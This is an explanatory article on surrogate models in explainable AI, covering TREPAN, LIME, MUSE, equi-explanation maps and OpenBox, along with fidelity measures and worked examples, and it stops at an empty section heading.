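# Faithful surrogate models: interpretable stand-ins for a neural network on part of its input or representation space

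## What is a surrogate model, and when is it faithful on part of a network's inputs?

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to a complicated one and study in its place. The complicated model is typically a neural network, a function with anywhere from a few dozen to many billions of numerical weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to a network can supply an input and record the output, but reading the weights rarely tells a person why the network produced that output, so the literature calls it a black box. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list only decision trees, rules and linear models as generally accepted by researchers as readable. A surrogate is a model of one of these kinds whose outputs approximate the network's, and its fidelity is the measured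 agreement between the two on a stated set of inputs.

The idea dates from the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that generates inputs, records the class that the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree from the results. They limited each tree to 15 internal nodes. On four data sets, ranging from heart-disease records to DNA sequences, the tree and the network gave the same class for 85.7% to 95.9% of the test cases. TREPAN approximates the whole network, but many later methods approximate it on only part of its inputs. For example, LIME fits a linear formula around a single input, and MUSE fits rules to subgroups of inputs.

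A surrogate that is substantially simpler than the network must differ from it on at least one input, if a function's complexity is measured, as in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If a surrogate g matched a network f on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. This result is weak, because the difference may be tiny and may occur on only one input. It also depends on the complexity of the function rather than the number of weights, so a simple surrogate can perfectly match a huge network that computes something simple. But when the function is complicated, an analyst who wants a simple surrogate must either accept errors somewhere or claim agreement on fewer inputs. The region is the set of inputs to which the claim applies.

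### The fitting objective

Let G be the class of readable models under consideration and R the region, understood as a set of inputs together with the probability of meeting each one. Fitting a surrogate then means choosing g from G to minimise

E[ d(f(x), g(x)) ] + λ · size(g), with x drawn from R.

The first term is the expected disagreement. Here d is a penalty for the gap between the two outputs on one input, and E averages that penalty over the region. The second term penalizes complexity, with a weight λ that the analyst sets. Vidal and Ferry (2026) give the objective in this general form in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Craven and Shavlik's limit of 15 nodes also controls complexity, but more crudely.

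The surrogate's objective does not include the true labels. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as accuracy calculated with the network's predictions in place of the true labels, so a good surrogate reproduces the network's mistakes too. High fidelity also does not ensure that the surrogate predicts the data well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found high-fidelity surrogates that predicted the data worse than linear models trained directly on it.

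A minimum that exists in theory may also be hard to find. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks of identical design, so a perfect match was possible. With a small network for handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and a harder image set, they agreed far less often, mainly because of difficulties in optimisation. Low fidelity therefore does not by itself prove that G was too simple.

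A very small network will serve as an example throughout. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units suffice to compute the absolute value exactly, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes:

f(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Let G be the straight lines, let d be the squared difference, and omit the penalty for size. If R is the interval [−1, 1] with all inputs equally likely, the best line is the constant 0.5, because any slope that improves the fit on the right worsens it equally on the left. This surrogate captures nothing about how the output depends on x. If we change only the region, to [0, 1], the line g(x) = x is exact.

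### Measures of fidelity

The choice of d also matters. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) remark in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that this choice is not specific to explanations, since the task is to compare two functions, and that any measure of fit will do. Four measures are common, and each leaves something out.

TREPAN's percentages measure the share of matching labels. This measure ignores confidence, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both turn into the same label, as Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. It also counts agreement that has nothing to do with imitation. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, although neither was trained to imitate the other. By the same arithmetic,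 TREPAN's tree and network had to agree on at least 83% of congressional voting records whatever the relation between them, because the network was right in 92.2% of cases and the tree in 90.8%. The reported fidelity of 95.9% is still impressive, but it should be compared with 83% rather than zero. As a control, Stanton and colleagues train a second student on a different teacher by the same procedure, then check whether the first student agrees with its own teacher more closely than the second student agrees with that same teacher.

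Mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − g(x))², suits numerical outputs and probabilities. For probabilities, Burger shows that it equals the extra loss the surrogate's forecasts would incur, under a standard squared-error score, if the network's probabilities were correct. But mean squared error has no built-in scale for judging whether a value is small. The constant 0.5 is useless as a surrogate, yet its mean squared error on [−1, 1] is only 1/12, or about 0.083.

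R-squared measures the surrogate's error relative to that of the best constant. It is 1 minus the ratio of their squared errors, so 1 means an exact match, 0 means no improvement on the constant, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the constant. If the network computes |x| on [−1, 1], the best constant is 0.5, which scores 0. The line g(x) = x is exact on [0, 1] but scores −7 on the whole interval. Burger generalises R-squared by letting the analyst choose a reference predictor other than a constant. R-squared doesn't show the absolute size of the error. On [−0.1, 0.1], the best line for |x| is the constant 0.05, which has a mean squared error below 0.001 but still an R-squared of 0. R-squared is undefined where the network's output is constant.

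Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the two models give to every class. If the network gives class i the probability p_i and the surrogate gives it q_i, the divergence on that input is the sum over classes of p_i · log(p_i / q_i), which is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.99 while the surrogate gives it 0.51. The predicted labels match, but the squared error is 0.23 and the divergence is 0.62 (in natural logarithms). Swapping the two models in the formula gives 1.57, so a report has to state the direction. The divergence is infinite when the surrogate gives zero probability to a class and the network does not, which is a problem for small trees whose leaves assign all the probability to one class. It also doesn't account for similarity between classes,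 so wrongly moving probability from "cat" to "dog" is penalized as much as moving the same amount from "cat" to "lorry".

All four are averages over the region, so they don't show where the errors are. Burger writes the overall squared error as a sum of the errors on separate parts of the region, each weighted by its probability. Suppose R is the interval [−0.25, 1]. The best line for |x| is now roughly 0.79x + 0.13, with an R-squared of 0.91, which most people would consider a good fit. But on the negative fifth of the region, the line rises where the network's output falls, and the mean squared error is about six times what it is on the rest. Rao separates expected error from worst-case error for this reason. A limit on the worst case also limits the average, but not the other way around.

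### Simplicity, fidelity and the size of the region

A surrogate's simplicity, its fidelity and the size of the region it covers trade off against one another. A single straight line can match |x| exactly on at most half of [−1, 1]. A slightly larger model, "if x is negative output −x, otherwise output x", is exact everywhere. For real networks, the extra size soon makes the surrogate hard to read. Craven and Shavlik concede that in some domains a faithful tree may have to be very large. Researchers use size to estimate readability, counting nonzero weights, tree depth or conditions in a rule, but Guidotti and colleagues call such counts a rough approximation.

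Rao shows that, for a fixed limit on complexity, the best achievable worst-case error in a neighbourhood is never higher than the best achievable over all inputs, because the best global surrogate is also a candidate locally. Average error can be higher in a smaller region, since shrinking the region helps only if it removes the part that is hard to approximate. For example, if the network computes |x|, the line g(x) = x has a mean squared error of only about 0.013 on [−1, 100], where nearly all the inputs are positive, but no line can do better than 0.083 on [−1, 1].

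The drawback of a small region is that the surrogate applies to few of the inputs that arise in practice. The fraction of inputs it applies to is called its coverage. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the analyst defined the neighbourhood, what fraction of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where local and global surrogates disagree. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid systems in which a readable model handles the inputs inside a region, the black box handles the rest, and coverage is optimised as part of the design.

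### Two meanings of "subspace"

The word "subspace" refers to two different restrictions in this literature. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "subspaces of the input space" to mean regions, which can be neighbourhoods of similar inputs or even single inputs. In linear algebra, a subspace is a set of directions, and in work on the insides of networks these are usually directions in the space of hidden activations, the numbers that the intermediate units produce. "Representation subspace" is a less ambiguous name for this second kind.

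The two-unit network shows how restricting the inputs differs from restricting the representation. Its hidden activations, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), define a point in a plane. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] keeps both activations but discards half of the inputs, and b is then always zero. Restricting the representation to the direction a + b keeps every input but discards the difference a − b, which equals x and which the output layer does not use. Since a + b equals |x| on all of [−1, 1], this one direction gives an exact linear account of the output, even though no straight line in x fits the output better than a constant on that region. The account is less readable, though, until someone works out what a + b means in terms of the input.

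### Matching outputs and matching steps

All the forms of fidelity above concern the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs.

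The formula √(x²) matches the network's output but not its mechanism. It equals |x| for every x, so as a surrogate it has perfect fidelity on any region, but it squares its input and takes a root, and neither unit of the network computes x². This hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the output, but it matters a good deal when the match holds only on the region, because, as Olah warns, a different mechanism may generalise differently on unfamiliar inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which fitted replacement parts turned a circuit of several successive steps into a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. Queries alone cannot show whether the mechanisms match in such cases, and testing the internal steps requires access to the network's activations.

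Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in the stronger sense, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Fidelity can be evidence of faithfulness in this sense only under an assumption they state explicitly, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Identical steps do produce identical outputs, so a surrogate whose outputs differ from the network's cannot be following the same steps. But identical outputs don't generally imply identical steps. For example, √(x²) and |x| are equal for every real x but can be computed differently. Poor fidelity therefore counts against a surrogate in either sense of faithfulness, while good fidelity establishes only the weaker one.

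Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Researchers had been refuting one explanation method after another by counterexample, which Jacovi and Goldberg think is unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and must fail on some input. A method might be faithful enough for one model or task but not another, or only on some parts of the input space. They leave the exact definitions to others.

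The fitting objective already grades a surrogate's outputs, one region at a time. The line g(x) = x has no error on [0, 1] and a mean squared error of 4/3 on [−1, 0]. A yes-or-no verdict would reject the line even though it matches the network exactly on half of [−1, 1]. Which region matters and how much error is tolerable still depend on the use, so the exact fit on [0, 1] doesn't help someone whose inputs are all negative.

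## How is the region chosen and the surrogate fitted?

An analyst can specify a region by picking one input and taking the inputs near it. This suits someone who wants to understand a particular output, such as the rejection of one loan application. The alternative is to state conditions, such as "over 50 and a smoker", and take every input that satisfies them, which suits someone who wants to know how the network treats a whole group. LIME is the best-known method that works with neighbourhoods, and MUSE works with conditions. Both need only the network's answers to queries. (Some networks also cut their inputs into regions on which they are exactly linear, but finding those regions takes access to the weights.)

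### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME first describes the input in terms a person can read, whatever form the network itself uses. A text becomes a list of its words, and an image becomes a list of patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A row of ones represents the original input, with a one for each word or patch, and changing a one to a zero represents removing that part. The procedure then has four steps.

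1. Perturb the input. LIME picks at random how many parts to keep and which ones, and repeats this thousands of times.
2. Query the network on each version. This requires something to put in place of the missing parts. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the missing patches. For text, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes replacing each missing word with a marker that stands for an unknown word.
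3. Weight each result by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two versions and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The original itself has a weight of 1, and distant versions have weights near zero.
4. Fit a linear formula with at most K nonzero coefficients, minimising the weighted squared error. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the coefficients by least squares.

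This is a special case of the general fitting objective. The penalty d is the squared difference, the limit K controls the surrogate's size, and the region R is the distribution of perturbed inputs after weighting. The analyst determines R by choosing the perturbation method, the distance measure and the width, rather than by drawing a boundary. Changing any of these choices changes which surrogate is best.

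An example in the 2016 paper shows what people use LIME for. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, LIME's formula gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% when Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on web pages about the two subjects.

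Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, so that they knew which words mattered. With explanations limited to ten words, LIME found over 90% of these words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the features a simple classifier uses, but the test did not check the size of the coefficients, and the classifiers were far simpler than most networks. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed samples and showing it to the user.

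### A text of two words

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review is "delightfully grim". Keeping or removing each word gives four versions to query. The network outputs 0.9 with both words, 0.8 with only "delightfully", 0.3 with only "grim", and 0.6 with neither. Let a be 1 if "delightfully" is present and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for "grim".

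If all four versions count equally, the best linear formula is 0.5 + 0.4a − 0.1b, which is off by exactly 0.1 on every version. The words interact. Adding "grim" lowers the output by 0.3 when "delightfully" is absent and raises it by 0.1 when "delightfully" is present, so an exact formula needs a product term: 0.6 + 0.2a − 0.3b + 0.4ab. The linear fit has an R-squared of 0.81, but it would suggest to a reader that "grim" counts against this review, when deleting the word from the actual review lowers the output.

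LIME's distance weights change the fit. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the software measures the distance d between two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their rows of ones and zeros, and the weight is exp(−d²/2ν²), with a default ν of 0.25. The full review gets a weight of 1, each one-word version about 0.50, and the empty version, at the maximum distance of 1, about 0.0003. If we use each version once and ignore any penalty on the coefficients, the fit becomes roughly 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.1b.

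| Words kept | Network | Equal weights | Default weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "delightfully" only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "grim" only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The coefficient of "grim" is now positive. The formula matches three versions almost exactly and misses the empty one by 0.4, which hardly affects the fit because that version has almost no weight. Each formula is the best linear fit for its own region, and the sign of b flips when ν is about 0.55, a little over twice the default. LIME coefficients are therefore hard to interpret without the width used to produce them.

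### The width of the neighbourhood

For tables of numbers, LIME's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that this is too large to count as local. They tried several widths on five data sets and measured each surrogate's error on 50,000 fresh points, drawn so that nearby points were as common as LIME's weights imply. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, trained on a wine data set with 13 features, the default width is about 2.7. LIME's root mean squared error on this network was 0.06 at a width of 0.1, 0.26 at a width of 1, 0.50 at the default and 0.81 at a width of 4. The error at a width of 4 is worse than that of a surrogate that always answers 0.5, which can't exceed 0.5 because the network's outputs are probabilities.

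The linear surrogate accounts for only part of the error. LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate, had an error of 0.27 at the default width and 0.34 at a width of 4. LIME samples points from the whole range of the data and then gives distant ones low weights, so few samples may have any appreciable weight. LEMON instead picks a random direction and a random distance from the explained input, so its samples already have the intended distribution. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, add that when the weights are small, the penalty on large coefficients can dominate the fit.

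Shrestha and colleagues combine LEMON's sampling with a more flexible surrogate, a sum of hinges. A hinge is a ReLU with a movable threshold, such as max(0, x − t). Two hinges at zero match |x| exactly. On the wine network, the error at the default width fell to 0.20, and across all their experiments it was on average 32% lower than LEMON's. But readers have to follow thresholds and interactions as well as coefficients.

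Narrowing the neighbourhood makes a linear surrogate more accurate, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give a limit on how quickly. Suppose the network's output is twice differentiable near the explained input, and let H be the Hessian there, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the output curves. If H is not zero, then for a small enough radius r, every linear surrogate has a root mean squared error of at least

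c · r² · ‖H‖,

where c is a positive constant. They label the result informal, but a one-dimensional case shows where the r² comes from. If the network computes x², and all inputs between −r and r are equally likely, the best line is the constant r²/3, with a root mean squared error of about 0.30r². Halving the radius cuts the error to a quarter, but no radius above zero removes it.

The best line here is a constant, as with |x| around zero, so its R-squared is 0 however small the error. Around x = 1, the slope is steep compared with the curvature, and the best line on [0.5, 1.5] has an R-squared of 0.98.

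The bound does not apply to the raw outputs of a ReLU network, which are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero within a piece and undefined where pieces meet. For |x|, a linear surrogate centred on 0.5 is exact for any radius up to 0.5. If the region is centred on 0 with radius r, the best line has an error of about 0.29r, which shrinks more slowly with r than the error from smooth curvature. Converting raw outputs to probabilities usually adds curvature, so the bound can matter for a ReLU network's probabilities even within one piece.

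Measured fits vary widely. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained a network with four hidden layers on each of eight tabular data sets and calculated the R-squared of LIME's linear surrogates on perturbed samples. The averages ranged from 0.24, for images of handwritten digits, to 0.89, for diabetes records. Replacing the linear surrogates with decision trees improved the fit on six data sets. On the other two, where the linear surrogates had fitted best, R-squared fell from 0.89 to 0.56 and from 0.87 to 0.51. When they reran LIME with fresh random samples, its coefficients barely changed on any data set. This was true even for Californian house prices, where the R-squared was only 0.30, so a stable explanation can still describe the network badly.

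### Errors near the explained input

LIME gives distant points less weight, but there are so many more of them than close ones that they can still dominate the fit and the score. Burger measured this effect on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which he trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. He chose 50 inputs near the decision boundary, where the network's predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one he drew 3,000 points from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and fitted a logistic surrogate, a linear formula with its output squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. He tested each surrogate on 4,500 new points from the same distribution.

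The surrogate's mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the explained input. Beyond a distance of 0.7, where 78% of the test points lay, it was 0.044. Only 4% of the points lay within 0.3. At the explained inputs, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Burger also reports Target-Model Skill, his generalisation of R-squared, which here compares the surrogate with a constant equal to the network's average output on the points used for fitting. The skill was 0.74 overall but 0.26 within 0.3, so the surrogate did well over the neighbourhood as a whole but was only slightly better than a constant near the input it was supposed to explain.

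The contrast is probably sharper than usual because all 50 inputs lie on the boundary between the classes, where the network's output changes fastest. The neighbourhoods were also large. The crescents span only about three units by one and a half, so a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 covers much of the data set. But the imbalance between near and far points gets worse with more features. In ten dimensions, the same Gaussian places fewer than two points in a billion within 0.3 of the centre. Burger recommends scoring a surrogate near the explained input as well as over the whole neighbourhood.

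### Unrealistic inputs

Perturbed inputs may also be unlike anything the network receives in use. Burger distinguishes unusual inputs from impossible ones. Unusual inputs arise when a method varies related features independently. In a set of breast-cancer measurements, for example, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. A detector flagged 66% of the pairs produced by independent noise as unusual, compared with 12% of those produced by noise that preserved the correlation.

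Noise can produce impossible inputs even when it preserves the correlations between features. Burger perturbed five numerical features from US census records, including capital gains and capital losses, which are recorded separately and cannot be negative. Independent noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of the generated records, and correlated noise did so in 73.2%. The rates are this high because, when both amounts are zero, symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative about three times in four. Sampling from similar real records broke no constraints.

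LIME's own sampler produced fewer physically impossible records, only 0.2% in a test with six census features, four of them categories such as occupation. But the detector flagged 35.9% of the sampler's records as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records that the detector had not seen before.

To see whether this affected the explanations, Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest at 250 census records, first with LIME's sampler and then with samples from each record's real neighbours. He tested both on the 50 nearest records from a held-out set. The mean squared error was 0.017 with LIME's sampler and 0.006 with the real neighbours, and the feature with the largest coefficient differed between the two in 90% of cases. Drawing a second sample of real neighbours changed the top feature in only 8% of cases, so chance does not account for the difference. The test favours the real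 neighbours because it also uses real records. LIME's samples also cover a wider range, so lack of realism may not be the only cause.

In another comparison, Burger shuffled each feature separately among the real neighbours, which breaks the links between features but keeps each one's range of values. The error rose only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, but the top feature changed in 20% of cases. This result is more troubling for anyone who reads the coefficients, because it shows that two surrogates can match a model about equally well on nearby records and still differ on which feature matters most.

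Unrealistic inputs can be useful to an engineer testing how a network handles corrupted data. But someone who asks how a bank's model treats plausible applicants needs a surrogate fitted to plausible applicants.

### Regions defined by rules

A LIME formula doesn't specify where it stops applying, so a doctor who has seen the explanation for one patient cannot tell whether it holds for the next. MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) addresses this by including the region in the explanation. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses "subspace" to mean a region of inputs.

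MUSE produces a two-level decision set. The outer level describes regions, and each region has its own if-then rules for predicting the network's label. In an invented example for a model that diagnoses depression, the outer condition could be "smokes and does not exercise", with the inner rules "if insomnia, then depressed" and "if under 30 and no insomnia, then healthy". Each rule is a triple (q, s, c), where q is the outer condition, s the inner condition and c the label. Both conditions are combinations of simple tests such as "age ≥ 50". An input that satisfies no rule gets the label that the network most often gives to such inputs. If several rules apply, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the network most often.

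To find candidates for q and s, MUSE lists the combinations of tests that hold for at least 1% of the data. It then looks for the set of rules with the highest weighted sum of five rewards:

- few tests in total, counting both levels;
- little overlap between the features in the outer conditions and those in the inner ones;
- few inputs that satisfy more than one rule;
- many inputs that satisfy at least one rule;
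- few inputs for which a rule's label differs from the network's.

Only the last reward concerns fidelity. Three constraints limit the number of rules (20 in the experiments), the number of tests in any one condition (7) and the number of distinct outer conditions (5). A user who cares about particular features, such as smoking and exercise, can have MUSE build the outer conditions from those features alone.

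Checking every possible set of rules would take too long, so MUSE uses a local search. It starts with the rule that has the highest score by itself, then deletes or replaces rules as long as this raises the score by more than a tiny factor. When no such change remains, it sets the chosen rules aside and searches again among the rest. After four rounds, it returns the best set found.

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that, with k constraints, the result of this search scores at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the best possible score, where δ is a small positive number. For three constraints this is about 1/5. The guarantee relies on the objective being submodular, which means that a rule adds at least as much to the score of a small set of rules as to the score of a larger set containing the small one.

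The guarantee applies to the optimisation and doesn't ensure fidelity. To keep all the rewards positive, MUSE subtracts each penalty from an upper bound, which can be very large. With 1,000 people and 50 candidates for each level, the bound for the overlap between rules is 1,000 × 2,500², or 6.25 billion, while covering every person adds only 1,000. An empty set of rules explains nothing, but it has no overlaps or disagreements, so if the five weights are equal it scores more than 99.9999% of the maximum, far above the required fifth. Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid this in practice by tuning the weights on 5% of the data, with checks on coverage and overlap.

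The proof also has a gap because it treats all three constraints as matroids. In a matroid, whenever one permitted set is smaller than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the constraint. The limit on distinct outer conditions lacks this property. Suppose the limit is two, and compare a set of two rules with different outer conditions to a set of three rules that share a third outer condition. Both sets are permitted, but adding any rule from the larger set to the smaller one would bring the number of outer conditions to three. The factor of 1/5 therefore doesn't follow from the cited theorem. This doesn't affect the measured results, which are the better reason to take MUSE seriously.

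### How well MUSE performed

The main experiment explained a five-layer network trained on the health records of about 33,000 people, some of them diagnosed with depression. It measured fidelity as the share of the network's labels that an explanation matched. MUSE matched about 80% with rules that averaged 10 tests each. The rival methods, two other rule learners and a version of LIME that used rules instead of lines, needed at least 20 tests per rule to do as well. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, describe an earlier version of the method, called BETA, and report about 85% for the same comparison. They found that BETA reached that level with 5 regions, while LIME needed about 20 local formulas.

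These are real gains in brevity, but a rule with 10 tests is still long. MUSE was also no better than one of the rival rule learners when compared by number of rules rather than rule length. The 80% is hard to judge without a baseline, because if the network classifies most people as healthy, a surrogate that classifies everyone as healthy will also match most of its labels. Coverage was high, with 95% to 98% of people satisfying at least one rule.

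Lakkaraju and colleagues then tested whether people could use the rules. They gave each of 33 participants an explanation from MUSE or one of the two rival rule learners, and asked five questions about how the model would classify certain patients. People with MUSE's rules answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took 160 seconds per question on average, compared with 89.2% in 231 seconds and 83.7% in 369 seconds for the other two groups. In a second study, 11 people answered the same questions with explanations customised to the features in each question. They answered 98.3% correctly and took 78 seconds on average.

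The samples are too small for the differences in accuracy to mean much. If the 33 participants were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the gap between 94.5% and 89.2% is about three answers. The differences in time are larger and more convincing, although customisation also saved people from having to find the relevant rules.

The studies scored an answer as correct if it followed from the rules the participant had read, even if the network's output was different. They therefore measure how well people understand the surrogate. At 80% fidelity, someone who followed the rules perfectly would still be wrong about the network in one case in five. A designer could even choose readable rules that hide what a network relies on, and this kind of test would not reveal it.

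A third study was meant to repeat the first with LIME, but in preliminary trials people found the questions almost impossible to answer because LIME's explanations didn't specify which formula applied to which patients. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead asked 12 people which type of explanation they would prefer for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. This is a fair objection to using LIME to understand groups of patients, but LIME was designed to explain one prediction at a time.

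### Boxes and trees

Other methods keep LIME's linear formulas but attach them to explicit regions. *Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) introduced maps whose regions are made of boxes, each specifying a range of values for every feature. The algorithm starts with one box around all the inputs of interest. For each corner, it finds the nearest point at which the classifier's label changes and fits a linear formula there. If the formulas at the corners differ by more than a set tolerance, it cuts the box in two along the feature that makes the most difference and repeats this on each half. Finally, it merges boxes with similar formulas. In one map for a heart-disease classifier, the formula for people aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364 gave cholesterol a weight of 0.68 and age a weight of 0.26. For people aged 63 to 77 with cholesterol below 284, age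 had the largest weight, at 0.45.

With four regions, the maps matched 86% and 88% of the classifiers' labels on two medical data sets. Applying the nearest of four well-chosen LIME explanations to each new input matched only 49% and 56%, when random guessing between the two possible labels would match about 50%. The maps took about five times as many numbers to write down as the LIME explanations. They also require much more computation as features are added, because a box in 13 dimensions has 8,192 corners.

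Chowdhury and colleagues compared the maps with MUSE in a study of 10 students. The students were 8.5% more accurate with MUSE at predicting the classifier's label, and 46% more accurate with the maps at naming the features that mattered most in part of the input space. The second result is weak evidence for the maps because the answer key came from LIME, and the formulas in the maps are designed to approximate LIME's.

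Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) argue in *Incremental XAI* that both methods are hard to read, because MUSE may use different features in each region, which makes the regions hard to compare, and equi-explanation maps have complicated boundaries. They use a linear model tree instead. The algorithm tries each feature and each threshold, fits a linear formula on each side, and keeps the split with the lowest total error. They then present the formula for unusual cases as a correction to the one for typical cases. For example, each bathroom might add $17,000 to the predicted price of a smaller house, and $51,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. But each split uses only one feature, so even a function as simple as |x₁ − x₂|, whose slope changes along a diagonal, would need many splits for a close fit.

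## When can the surrogate equal the network exactly?

The raw outputs of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so a single linear formula (possibly with a constant term) can match them exactly on each piece. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, which calculates the formulas and the boundaries of the pieces from the network's weights.

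### Activation patterns and polytopes

Each ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and is on if the result is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for an input lists which hidden units are on. Two inputs with the same pattern go through the same sequence of linear operations, and a chain of linear operations is itself linear, so one linear formula gives the output for both.

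The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. In this literature, a polytope may extend to infinity. A first-layer unit is on when its weighted sum is positive. This is a linear inequality in the inputs, so it holds on one side of a flat boundary. A second-layer unit receives the first layer's outputs, which are linear in the inputs once the pattern is fixed, so its condition is also a linear inequality in the inputs. The same argument works for every later layer. The polytope is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities.

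For a single input, OpenBox works as follows.

1. Run the network and note the activation pattern.
2. Multiply the active weights. With one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then, throughout the polytope, f(x) = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂). Each further layer adds another pair of factors.
3. List one inequality per hidden unit, and drop any that the others already imply.

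A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The scores are linear within a polytope, so the surrogate also reproduces the probabilities if it applies the same softmax. The coefficients in step 2 are the gradient of the raw output, which some methods use as importance scores.

### A network with two units

Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 1).

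We label the units A and B, in that order. They have four possible patterns. The last column of the table shows the original network's output at one point from each polytope, and the formula gives the same output at each of these points.

| Units on | Polytope | Formula | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > 1 | x₂ + 1 | at (2, 1), 3 − 1 = 2 |
| A only | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ | at (0, 1), 1 − 0 = 1 |
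| B only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > 1 | 1 − x₁ | at (2, −3), 0 − 1 = −1 |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1 | 0 | at (0, −1), 0 − 0 = 0 |

In matrix form, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), b₁ is (0, −1), W₂ is (1, −1) and b₂ is 0. With both units on, the product W₂DW₁ is (0, 1) and the constant is 1, which gives x₂ + 1. Switching B off changes the coefficients to (1, 1) and the constant to 0, which gives x₁ + x₂.

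Where both units are on, x₁ has no effect on the output, because raising x₁ by 0.1 raises both units by 0.1 and the output layer subtracts one from the other. This holds only inside the polytope. If we start at (2, 1) and lower x₁ to 0, we cross the boundary at x₁ = 1, and the output falls from 2 to 1.

The inequalities determine how far from an input its formula stays exact. The distance from an input to a unit's boundary is the absolute value of the unit's weighted sum at that input, divided by the length of its coefficient vector. From (2, 1), the boundary x₁ = 1 is 1 away, and the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 0 is 3/√2, or about 2.1, away. The formula x₂ + 1 is therefore exact for every input within a distance of 1 from (2, 1).

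### OpenBox on small classifiers

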